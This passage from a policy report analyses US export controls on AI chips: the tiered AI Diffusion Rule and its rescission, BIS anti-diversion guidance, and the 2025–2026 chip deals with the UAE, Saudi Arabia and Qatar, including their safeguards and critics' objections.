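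Shell companies were harder to deal with, since BIS relied on what buyers told it. It examined the ownership of validated end users closely, including minority stakes and managers' backgrounds. But a small buyer only had to sign a statement, which BIS might not see until 30 days after the chips had left. The limit per ultimate parent depended on the buyer being honest about its parent. Ten shell companies that appeared to have different owners could together buy 17,000 H100s a year without a licence and outside the country cap. Similarly, in the allied group, a front company in Japan that appeared to be Japanese-owned could buy 15,000 H100s with one certificate, which the exporter did not need to send to BIS.

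Gibson Dunn notes that BIS was again acting partly because of purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In a country like Malaysia, the 2023 licence requirement for these subsidiaries had depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's parent. The new worldwide requirement meant that an exporter needed a licence or an exception for every buyer, and none of the exceptions for data-centre chips covered a company with a Chinese parent. BIS also extended its presumption of denial to these subsidiaries in every country.

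This test still depended on the location of a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. A company headquartered in Singapore with no parent in China could pass it, even if it had Chinese founders and Chinese minority investors. The checks on foreign influence would have made it hard for such a company to become a validated end user, but it could still use the low-volume exception or apply for an ordinary licence like any other Singaporean company.

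Gibson Dunn writes that BIS hoped to close the "loophole" that let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, but the rule's limits on remote access were much narrower. Validated end users, and buyers using the exception for the allied group, could not rent out chips to train a model above the 10^26 threshold for a company from outside that group. Validated end users also had to keep Chinese military and intelligence organisations from using their chips. BIS said explicitly that it was not prohibiting validated end users from renting out chips for inference (running finished models), and would prohibit this only if it placed the same limits on data centres in the United States. The White House presented this as intended, saying the rule would still permit "general-purpose applications from telecommunications to banking".

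A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad to run its models, or to train models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Small buyers did not have to promise anything specific about renting, but their size somewhat limited the risk, because 1,700 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need almost five years to perform 10^26 operations. For other cloud companies, BIS added a new red flag that addressed the export of finished models more than the customer's use of the chips. If a customer from outside the allied group wanted to train a model above the threshold, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it and, if so, make sure that someone applied for a licence.

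Harithas cites projections that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the country's expected total. The rule would have limited this indirectly, because Malaysian data centres would have had to obtain their chips within the country cap or as validated end users, or rent space to American companies subject to the 7% limit. But once a data centre had the chips, ByteDance could have kept renting them for most purposes.

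## The case for and against the tiers, and their cancellation in May 2025

BIS never enforced the caps, so the dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule was about its expected effects. Biden officials defended the rule, and the House Select Committee on the CCP urged them to proceed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. The loudest opponents were Nvidia and Oracle, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary published the day the rule came out.

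Companies on both sides had money at stake. Nvidia wanted to sell chips abroad, and Oracle wanted to build data centres there. Anthropic and OpenAI lobbied for wider controls. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that both companies would benefit if fewer competitors emerged outside the United States.

### The case for a worldwide rule

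A cap limits smuggling even if BIS never catches a smuggler. Under the 2023 rule, traders in Malaysia could divert as many chips as they could buy. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, if every chip licensed for Malaysia had ended up in China, the loss would have been about 50,000 H100s over three years, plus any that leaked from small orders and approved data centres. But smugglers who moved from country to country could have obtained far more, because the caps of about 150 countries add up to roughly 7.5 million H100s.

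Supporters expected the worldwide licence requirement to make it harder for smugglers to evade controls by switching countries. If exports to every country in the middle group require a licence, a smuggler gains much less by moving from Malaysia to Thailand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* presents the rule as the latest in a series of revisions, each prompted by smuggling and front companies. The allied group remained open, however, so the argument also depended on governments such as Japan's and Germany's catching diversion themselves.

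A published rule also seemed likely to be faster than negotiating each case. According to the Carnegie Endowment, G42 got its chips only after months of talks. The Biden administration considered the result a success, but the talks frustrated most of the people involved, and officials did not think they could repeat them for every country and company. They wanted a standard approval that a company could earn once. Harithas expected even the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which was in the middle group, to welcome the added clarity.

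In a paper of 14 January 2025, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, RAND researcher Lennart Heim described the United States as using computing power as leverage over how AI spreads worldwide. Countries wanted American chips, so Washington could ask for security measures and distance from Chinese suppliers in return. It also wanted to keep the largest training clusters at home or with close allies, as BIS said when it announced the rule. This leverage lasts only while buyers have no good alternative, which was a reason to use it early.

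### One cap for very different countries

The uniform cap was the easiest part of the rule to criticise. Harithas, writing for CSIS, called the middle group a catch-all for countries that differed widely in trustworthiness and AI ambitions. Malaysia would have suffered most. It had 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3,500 by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 50,000 allowed under the cap would have used 70 megawatts, or about 4% of the capacity Malaysia was preparing for such chips.

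Supporters could reply that few countries were in this position. Harithas counted only four in the middle group with more than 1,000 megawatts planned. The Carnegie Endowment thought the rule would have little effect on most countries, because it mainly concerned the few able to build large AI data centres. Those countries could also exceed the cap through validated end users.

Harithas did not think this would satisfy them. Even governments that were unlikely to lead in AI might resent being told they may not try, whether or not they ever reached the limit. Harithas proposed a new "Tier 2A" for countries that had invested heavily in AI data centres and agreed to improve their export enforcement. They would get larger caps and faster approvals, and BIS would review the figures every year.

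The uniform cap was also poorly matched to risk. In November 2026, BIS listed only five countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. Four of them (Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil) are among the countries that Harithas had expected the caps to hurt most. BIS could have set tighter terms for such countries in 2025 without also capping Switzerland and Portugal. But it would have had to know where the risk lay before smugglers reacted, and supporters of a worldwide rule doubted it could.

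### A divided Europe

Goods normally move freely within the European Union, but only ten of its 27 members were in the allied group. A German company that had bought H100s under the allied exception would have needed permission to move them to its own data centre in Poland. Goujon and colleagues wrote that the rule fractured the EU's internal market, and they found the choice of which members to include in the allied group curious. Austria, for example, was in the middle group with Poland and the Baltic states.

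The defence of the tiers was that BIS was judging countries' export enforcement, not their loyalty. Harithas writes that Washington had flagged some partners in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. But BIS published no scores or tests that would have shown Poland where it fell short, and the rule contained no procedure for joining the allied group. Poland could negotiate to double its cap, but that would not have restored the free movement of chips within the EU.

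This objection rested on a division visible in the published list rather than on a forecast, though how much harm the division would do was uncertain. Harithas predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, "and bitterly so". The Trump administration later cited damage to diplomatic relations as one reason for cancelling the rule, and ClickOnDetroit's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that both other countries and the technology industry had complained.

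### Caps that could become outdated

Harithas complained that the caps would shrink as chips improved. Supporters could answer that the total computing power allowed stayed the same and that BIS planned to set new country caps after 2027. Still, a buyer planning a data centre in 2025 could not know the later caps. Harithas also admitted that future gains in chip performance were hard to predict, so the caps might have tightened faster or more slowly than calculated.

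Goujon and colleagues raised the separate problem that caps on computing power would matter less if developers could build leading models with much less of it. On 20 January 2025, a week after BIS published the rule, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, and charged users about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1.

Goujon and colleagues disagreed, arguing that developers with many chips would also adopt DeepSeek's methods and use them to build better models. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 also perform better with more computing power while answering a question, so chips remain valuable after training. That strengthened the case for controlling chips but exposed a weakness in this rule, whose limits on renting them applied mainly to training.

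### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Its executive vice-president, Ken Glueck, rejected the suggestion that the rule protected American cloud companies from foreign competition, writing that these companies needed the government "to get out of the way". According to Goujon and colleagues, the large cloud companies broadly opposed the rule because of its compliance costs and because it could limit their growth in attractive markets.

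The requirement that American cloud companies keep at least half of their computing power in the United States would have changed little at first. Supporters pointed out that well over half of the world's AI computing power was already there. Harithas even expected American cloud companies to gain customers. For example, a Malaysian company that had borrowed billions to build a data centre would have to make loan payments while it waited for BIS to approve it as a validated end user, so it would probably lease the space to an American company that already had approval. Goujon and colleagues thought other countries might respond with competition cases.

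The more serious warning was that buyers would turn to China. Nvidia opposed the caps partly because they might create an opening for Huawei, its main Chinese rival in AI chips. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the rule. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the senators argued that countries would choose "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology.

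Biden officials had considered this for about a year and replied that China could not export many AI chips while it was still short of them at home. The Carnegie Endowment noted that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips. Harithas cites an estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910B performs 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that China would make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States.

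These figures supported the officials' view for 2025, but China's position could improve. Goujon and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had raised the share of usable Ascend chips it produced from 20% to 40% within a year. Harithas accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term and worried more about later years. Countries that resented the caps might develop modest chips of their own and build on free Chinese models, gradually reducing their dependence on the United States without openly siding with China.

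The caps never applied, so nobody can say whether they would have driven buyers away. In November 2026, BIS still thought Chinese companies' demand for rented American chips was large enough to need a new rule. That fits the officials' view that China was short of advanced chips, though it is weaker evidence of how many Huawei could export. Goujon and colleagues saw companies outside China adopting DeepSeek's free model within weeks of its release, before anyone had to comply with the caps, so cancelling the rule could not remove competition from free Chinese models.

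### The administrative burden

The Carnegie Endowment thought much of the rule's concept was sound but found the text full of compromises and special cases, and warned that BIS would have to run the system competently to avoid long delays. Harithas thought American cloud companies would become validated end users much more easily than their competitors in the middle tier, because they already had most of the necessary security systems.

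The White House answered that the exception for small orders was an improvement on the existing system. That was true for a university in Kazakhstan, but for a large data centre company in Malaysia almost every step was new. Harithas hoped that BIS would spend less time on routine licences and could move staff to enforcement, but that depended on how many companies applied for the new approvals.

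### The order not to enforce

Analysts disagreed about what the Trump administration would do with the rule. In February 2025 Harithas thought Trump would more likely than not keep and expand it, because the caps gave Washington something to bargain with. Goujon and colleagues expected the administration to simplify the tiers and make deals with individual countries. They thought this would suit the UAE, which was investing in American AI infrastructure, better than the European countries then in trade disputes with Trump.

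Goujon and colleagues were closer to what happened. The Trump administration cancelled the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It announced deals with Gulf governments the same week.

Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The main reasons BIS gave were that the new requirements would have burdened companies, stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the cancellation and to issue a replacement later. In another statement, quoted by Jenner & Block, it called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said the replacement would be much simpler.

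Both reasons were objections that companies and analysts had already raised. BIS did not explain in the announcement how it would stop chips from being rerouted through countries where buyers needed no licence. Its immediate response to diversion was to publish three guidance documents the same day.

### Guidance in place of caps

The first document concerned Chinese chips. US rules forbid anyone to deal in a controlled item that they know is connected to an export violation. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that BIS announced it would presume such a violation for certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. A company in Malaysia or Brazil could therefore face penalties for buying, storing or using them. The administration had dropped the caps that critics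 said would send buyers to Huawei, and was now trying to discourage those buyers directly.

The second, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with data centres that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Sellers might need a licence to supply such a data centre if they knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A licence might also be needed if the data centre used chips it already had to train such a model, or if an American provided services that supported the training. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and companies may not avoid it by deliberately ignoring the facts.

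This did not restrict most ordinary renting. A Chinese company could still train a commercial model in a Malaysian data centre if nobody had reason to expect a military use. But BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for business that US law does not otherwise cover.

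The third document was practical. In BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau listed 11 warning signs, including:

- a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or greatly increased its purchases afterwards
- a large order for a home address, or for a freight company with no obvious use for AI servers
- a buyer that will not reveal where its parent company has its headquarters
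- a data centre that cannot show it has enough power, cooling or space to run the chips
- a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS also said sellers should check when a new customer was founded and who owns it, ask for a signed statement of how it will use the chips, and get written confirmation that the data centre can run them. It recommended visiting the site or using an independent auditor. It also called for extra scrutiny of data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for such servers, which is enough for about 7,000 H100s at the same assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

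These checks addressed shell companies and remote access more directly than a country cap did. A site visit might reveal that a supposed data centre was an empty office, which a cap would not. But the guidance set no limit on quantity and relied on sellers to question customers they wanted to keep. It was not a regulation, and a seller in an unrestricted country did not have to send BIS the results. It did put sellers on notice, making it harder for one that ignored an obvious warning sign to claim ignorance later. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* treats the guidance as an increase in what companies had to do, despite the end of the caps.

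### A cancelled rule that stayed in the regulations

The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the export regulations, where it had been since January (Federal Register, 2025). Kessler's order governed what officials enforced, but BIS had to publish another rule to delete the text. In *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), the law firm Akin accurately wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission.

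Jenner & Block expected the formal notice shortly, but the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026. Anyone who sold H100s to a Brazilian company without a licence was therefore relying on an instruction to officials not to enforce the requirement. The government could withdraw that instruction much faster than it could write a new regulation.

The announcement also did not say whether companies could keep using the rule's exceptions, which had been available since January. This mattered most in places like Kazakhstan, where the 2023 licence requirement still applied and the low-volume exception would have removed it for small orders. The cancellation was generally meant to leave the earlier chip controls unaffected, and Steptoe wrote in May 2025 that it did. But the AI Diffusion Rule had moved or rewritten some of those controls, including the one on Chinese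 companies' foreign subsidiaries, and BIS took a year to confirm that the subsidiary control still applied.

### Ideas for a replacement

Jenner & Block listed several options for BIS in 2025. BIS could require licences worldwide, without tiers. This would treat Poland and France alike and leave no unrestricted country for smugglers to use, but BIS would have to handle far more applications from allies. It could abolish the exception for small orders, which shell companies might have abused, but universities and hospitals would then face more paperwork. It could restrict only Southeast Asia and other known smuggling centres, which would spare most buyers but might push smugglers elsewhere. Or it could negotiate with governments one at a time, using access to chips as leverage but accepting the delays that the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to avoid.

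The law firm Miller & Chevalier predicted in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that BIS would simplify sales to important markets while cracking down on diversion to China. Steptoe thought countries outside the old allied group might win better access to chips through trade talks. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended tailored agreements with Brazil and India (CNAS (2025)). It also supported more data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in AI computing power.

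## Deals with single governments, May 2025 to 2026: the Gulf states and others

The Trump administration announced its first AI chip deals the week it cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, while the president was touring Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Buyers in all three countries had needed licences since 2023 because the countries were on BIS's missile list, so Washington could bargain over licences. Press reports and official announcements since then put the number of chips on offer at well over a million. The licences whose size the US government or the buyers have disclosed cover only about 75,000 chips, though the main buyers in the UAE have not needed a licence since July 2026.

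### How a deal becomes a shipment

On 15 May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, beginning with a 1-gigawatt site. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The plan came with a framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, which neither appears to have published. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) summarises the framework in a few sentences, mentioning "joint commitments" to protect technology and a working group, due within 30 days, to carry them out.

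The other government commits to something in return. The White House said that the UAE would invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, as quoted in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) also lists more than $200 billion of commercial deals and faster progress on $1.4 trillion of investment that the UAE had already pledged. These pledges were only partly concessions, because Emirati funds wanted to invest in America and the United States agreed in the same framework to make that easier.

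Under the framework, BIS still had to license each buyer before any chips could ship, and it took four months to approve the first one. Microsoft says it was the first company to obtain licences for the UAE under the Trump administration, in September 2025. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reported that BIS issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips after the UAE committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. G42 received approval on 19 November, six months after the announcement.

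In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce made G42's approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS was still discussing these with the company.

Saudi Arabia followed a similar path, but companies did more of the negotiating. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, put the Saudi deal of May 2025 at more than $80 billion of AI investments, spread over several agreements between companies. Humain, the main Saudi buyer, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It received its approval on the same day as G42, for the same quantity and under the same general conditions. By then the Commerce Department was also referring to an AI partnership agreement between the U.S. and Saudi governments.

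### What was promised, licensed and delivered

The best-known figure for the UAE, 500,000 chips a year, comes from press reports citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, reported that a preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025 to at least 2027, and possibly to 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the rest for data centres they might build in the UAE. The sources warned that the terms could change.

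If all 500,000 chips a year were B200s, they would equal about 1.1 million H100s. G42's share over three years would be about 680,000 H100-equivalents, and more with newer chips. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate of 1 million to 1.5 million over the life of the deal. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, G42 could have had at most 320,000 at the start of 2027, and only as a validated end user that met BIS's published security conditions.

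The licences disclosed in 2025 were much smaller. Microsoft's covered GB300s equivalent to 60,400 A100s, which is about 19,000 H100-equivalents or roughly 5,000 GB300s. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At about 60,000 TPP per chip, each company could receive around 133,000 H100-equivalents. The 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 that G42 was supposed to get every year, but still more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed either company at the end of 2025.

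Nobody has published a count of deliveries. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (August 2026) that G42 had received a first batch of chips and Humain had received some. In October 2026 Humain announced plans for a further 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The announcement does not confirm any deliveries, but the planned capacity would be enough for about 42,000 chips at about 2 kilowatts each.

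BIS changed the system for the UAE on 10 July 2026. It had been licensing one buyer at a time, and now it let a list of approved buyers receive AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register names three kinds:

- agencies of the Emirati government, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

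BIS set no limit on how many chips these buyers may receive, so the cap of 500,000 a year, if it was ever agreed, no longer restricts them. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

G42 and Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends their approval. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or apply again. Leber and colleagues cite a reported promise by Emirati officials that American investors would own most of G42.

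Qatar waited longest for chips. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that US companies operate. QAI's share is one third, compared with the one fifth that the draft UAE deal gave G42. Qatar did not get the UAE's special status.

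Qatar's limit is also set in chips rather than TPP. Qatar will have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents if it fills the limit with GB300s, and it can have more computing power under the same limit if it waits for Nvidia's next generation.

| Buyer | Quantity | H100-equivalents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All buyers in the UAE | 500,000 chips a year, 2025 to 2027 | 1.1 million a year, if B200s | Draft terms from unnamed sources |
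| Microsoft in the UAE | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 | Licensed in September 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 |
| G42 | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 | Authorised in November 2025, first batch delivered; no licence needed since July 2026 |
| Humain | 35,000 GB300s | 133,000 | Authorised in November 2025, some delivered |
| QAI | 100,000 chips through 2028 | 380,000, if GB300s | Agreed in November 2026 |
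| US operators in Qatar | 200,000 chips through 2028 | 760,000, if GB300s | Agreed in November 2026 |

Israel expects chips on a similar scale without needing this kind of deal. Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips there by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Israel belongs to the partner group A:6, and as of July 2026 BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for ordinary Israeli buyers.

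### The terms that remain secret

The headline quantities for G42, Humain and Qatar and the full text of the July 2026 rule are therefore public, but the framework agreements, the individual licences and their security conditions are not. The public also does not know how much the UAE had to invest before BIS would issue licences, or whether it has invested that much.

Soon after the Gulf tour, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not disclosed some crucial terms and might not have decided them. Six months later BIS had approved the sales to G42 and Humain, but the people who described the sales to Bloomberg would not discuss the specific security conditions (Hawkins, in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*). The announcement about Qatar mentions conditions on physical access, remote access and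 checks on customers, but does not say what they are.

Some of this secrecy has ordinary reasons. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential to protect companies' business information, and a detailed account of a site's security could help someone evade it. But BIS published 19 paragraphs of conditions for validated end users in January 2025. It could also publish a standard set of conditions for the Gulf, leaving out details specific to one site.

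### What the safeguards could stop

The two governments and the companies have described four main safeguards: American operators, customer screening, reports to BIS, and a monitoring system that G42 has promised to build. The table shows what each could do about the four routes of diversion if it worked as described.

| Safeguard | Smuggling | False or shell buyer | Chinese company's subsidiary | Remote access |
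|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies run the data centre | Strong, since they would notice missing servers | Strong, since BIS knows the operator | Strong, since the subsidiary never owns the chips | Depends on which customers they accept |
| Customer screening | None | Finds false customers if it checks their real owners | Finds subsidiaries that try to rent | The main defence |
| Reports to BIS | Useful if someone counts the chips on site | Weak, since a dishonest buyer would write its own reports | Weak, for the same reason | Useful only if the reports name customers |
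| G42's monitoring | Strong if the location checks work | None before delivery | None for purchases by other companies | Useful if US officials can see who is logged in |

American operators offer the most protection against smuggling, because a company such as Microsoft or Oracle would risk its whole business with the US government if servers disappeared from its data centre. In May 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American companies would operate the data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus. But G42 and Humain also buy chips in their own names, and Lutnick's statement did not cover everything they own elsewhere.

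Having an American operator does less to control who rents the computing power. In 2025 the two governments reserved the campus's computing power for "US hyperscalers", the largest American cloud companies, and "approved cloud service providers". Those companies rent to others, so the restriction limits who runs the servers but not who uses them. The governments promised to work together to improve the checks on customers. A good check would identify each customer's ultimate parent company and be repeated when the ownership changed. Whether the licences required this is not public.

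BIS says it will monitor compliance and already has an export control officer in the UAE. That officer would have to watch both a very large site and the rest of a busy trading hub. In a commentary on the deals, CEPA, a Washington think tank, described the agency responsible for enforcement as understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped.

G42's monitoring plan is the most ambitious of the four safeguards. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to build an "assurance framework" for its American chips, with three parts. First, a continuously updated record would show where each chip is, who controls it and what G42 has authorised it to do. Second, the chips would run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of both governments. G42 screens staff there, restricts who can enter the building or log in, records activity and keeps regulated systems separate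 from others. Third, G42 wants to use cryptography to track how customers use the computing power, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Location checks would make it much harder to move chips to China unnoticed. Tracking tokens could reveal a customer that used far more computing power than its stated business needed, but not who owns that customer.

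G42 would be monitoring itself, which is the plan's weakness. It promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live feed to an annual meeting. It gave no date for finishing the system and did not say what would happen if a check failed. An independent auditor, or US officials with direct access to the records, would make the promise much more convincing.

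Leber and colleagues argue that the July 2026 rule ended the limits on Chinese companies' remote access in the UAE, because those limits were conditions of export licences that approved buyers no longer needed. The rule supports much of this reading. BIS required every recipient and end user of the chips to be approved, so G42 could not resell them to an unlisted company in Dubai. But a customer that only rents computing power receives no chips. BIS also kept its restrictions on military and weapons uses, but these do not cover most commercial renting.

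*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the rule BIS issued in November to increase scrutiny of data centres abroad. If BIS holds G42 to the rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies, the rule restores much of what lapsed in July. There was still a four-month gap, though no public evidence shows that a Chinese company used it.

The July rule also controls how chips reach the UAE less strictly than the old licences did. The recipient and end users must be on the list, but the purchaser and any intermediary do not have to be. A trader could therefore buy chips for G42 and divert them on the way. G42 would presumably report missing servers, so diverting a large order this way would be risky. For a small order, it might be easier to recruit a corrupt official at a government agency, because BIS approved the agencies as a group without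 naming each one.

### The critics' case

Critics' concerns about China began with G42's earlier links to the country. CEPA questioned whether the Trump administration would impose rules as strict as those attached to G42's 2024 arrangement with Microsoft, and whether the UAE would follow them. Leber and colleagues wrote that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in exchange for its improved status in July 2026, and had offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The framework is secret, so it could contain commitments that outsiders cannot see, but a promise to end a partnership with a Chinese company would be hard to carry out unnoticed.

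There is also a conflict of interest. MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state, put $2 billion into the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid in USD1, a digital token worth one dollar and issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family (ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). The company can earn interest on the dollars that back the token, so a $2 billion payment is valuable to it. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked BIS's July 2026 plan to favour licence applications involving MGX and called for Lutnick to testify.

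None of this proves that MGX bought favourable treatment. The administration had wanted to sell chips to the Gulf since May 2025, and it treated several other companies at least as well. But BIS did not explain in the rule why it singled out MGX. When the conditions are secret and the president's family does business with one of the buyers, outsiders cannot tell whether officials set the conditions for security reasons alone. A tiered framework is less exposed to this problem, because every buyer in a class gets the same published terms.

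The size of the clusters worries critics even if no chips are diverted. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, calculated that the 5-gigawatt campus could hold up to 2.5 million B200s, more than any other major AI project announced by then, as The National (2025) reported. That is about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. A government with a cluster of that size on its territory could gain influence over the companies that depend on the cluster. The cluster might also become a target for anyone who wants to steal an advanced model's weights. Leber and colleagues think such theft will be harder to prevent now that the United States has less legal authority and can see less of what happens there. They also say the war in the region makes companies slow to build.

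### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the deals first point to American leverage. The Gulf states have money, energy and ambitious plans for AI, but only the United States can supply enough advanced chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Washington can make continued access depend on concessions, because export controls limit the number and quality of the chips that Chinese companies produce. Egan also favoured partnerships in the Gulf, provided that the most advanced training stayed in the United States and its closest allies and that neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia overtook the United States in computing power.

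The UAE's promise to match its data centres in Abu Dhabi, gigawatt for gigawatt, with data centres in the United States is relevant to that second condition. However, the promise would not limit the size of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the governments have not published a timetable that would show whether the American data centres are keeping pace.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Carnegie Endowment, May 2025) that a few factors would show whether Trump had used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks. In August 2026, they and Leber concluded that the administration had given away control over computing power and asked for very little.

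They are right about the order of events. Washington had the most leverage while G42 needed a licence for each large purchase, and it gave up that advantage before G42 had become an American company. It kept some leverage, because the expiry date of 6 April 2027 gives G42 a strong reason to behave well until then, and BIS could take a company off the list afterwards. But by then G42 may already have many chips, and BIS has no practical way to take them back.

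Defenders can also say that a few enormous data centres are easier to watch than thousands of small buyers. The Abu Dhabi campus is to cover 10 square miles, so nobody could hide it, and inspectors would know where to find the servers. This is a good argument about smuggling, and it explains why the deals look safer in that respect than open sales in Southeast Asia, where BIS had no list of buyers. The argument is much weaker for remote access, because a Chinese customer's work would look the same from outside as anyone else's.

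The companies involved say the new arrangements increase security. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary on the July rule "inaccurate". G42 (2025) described the November 2025 approval as a step from planning to deployment, including for a 1-gigawatt cluster that it is building for OpenAI. American companies will be among the main users of that cluster, and they have good reason to guard against theft because they have their own models to protect. They have less reason to turn away a paying customer whose ownership is unclear.

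The Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the approvals for G42 and Humain as a regulatory precedent. That precedent could help other buyers by showing them what to offer, but it could also weaken the terms over time. Leber and colleagues expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the UAE's new status. Each country that gets it would have reason to treat the previous country's terms as the minimum it should accept.

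### Pax Silica

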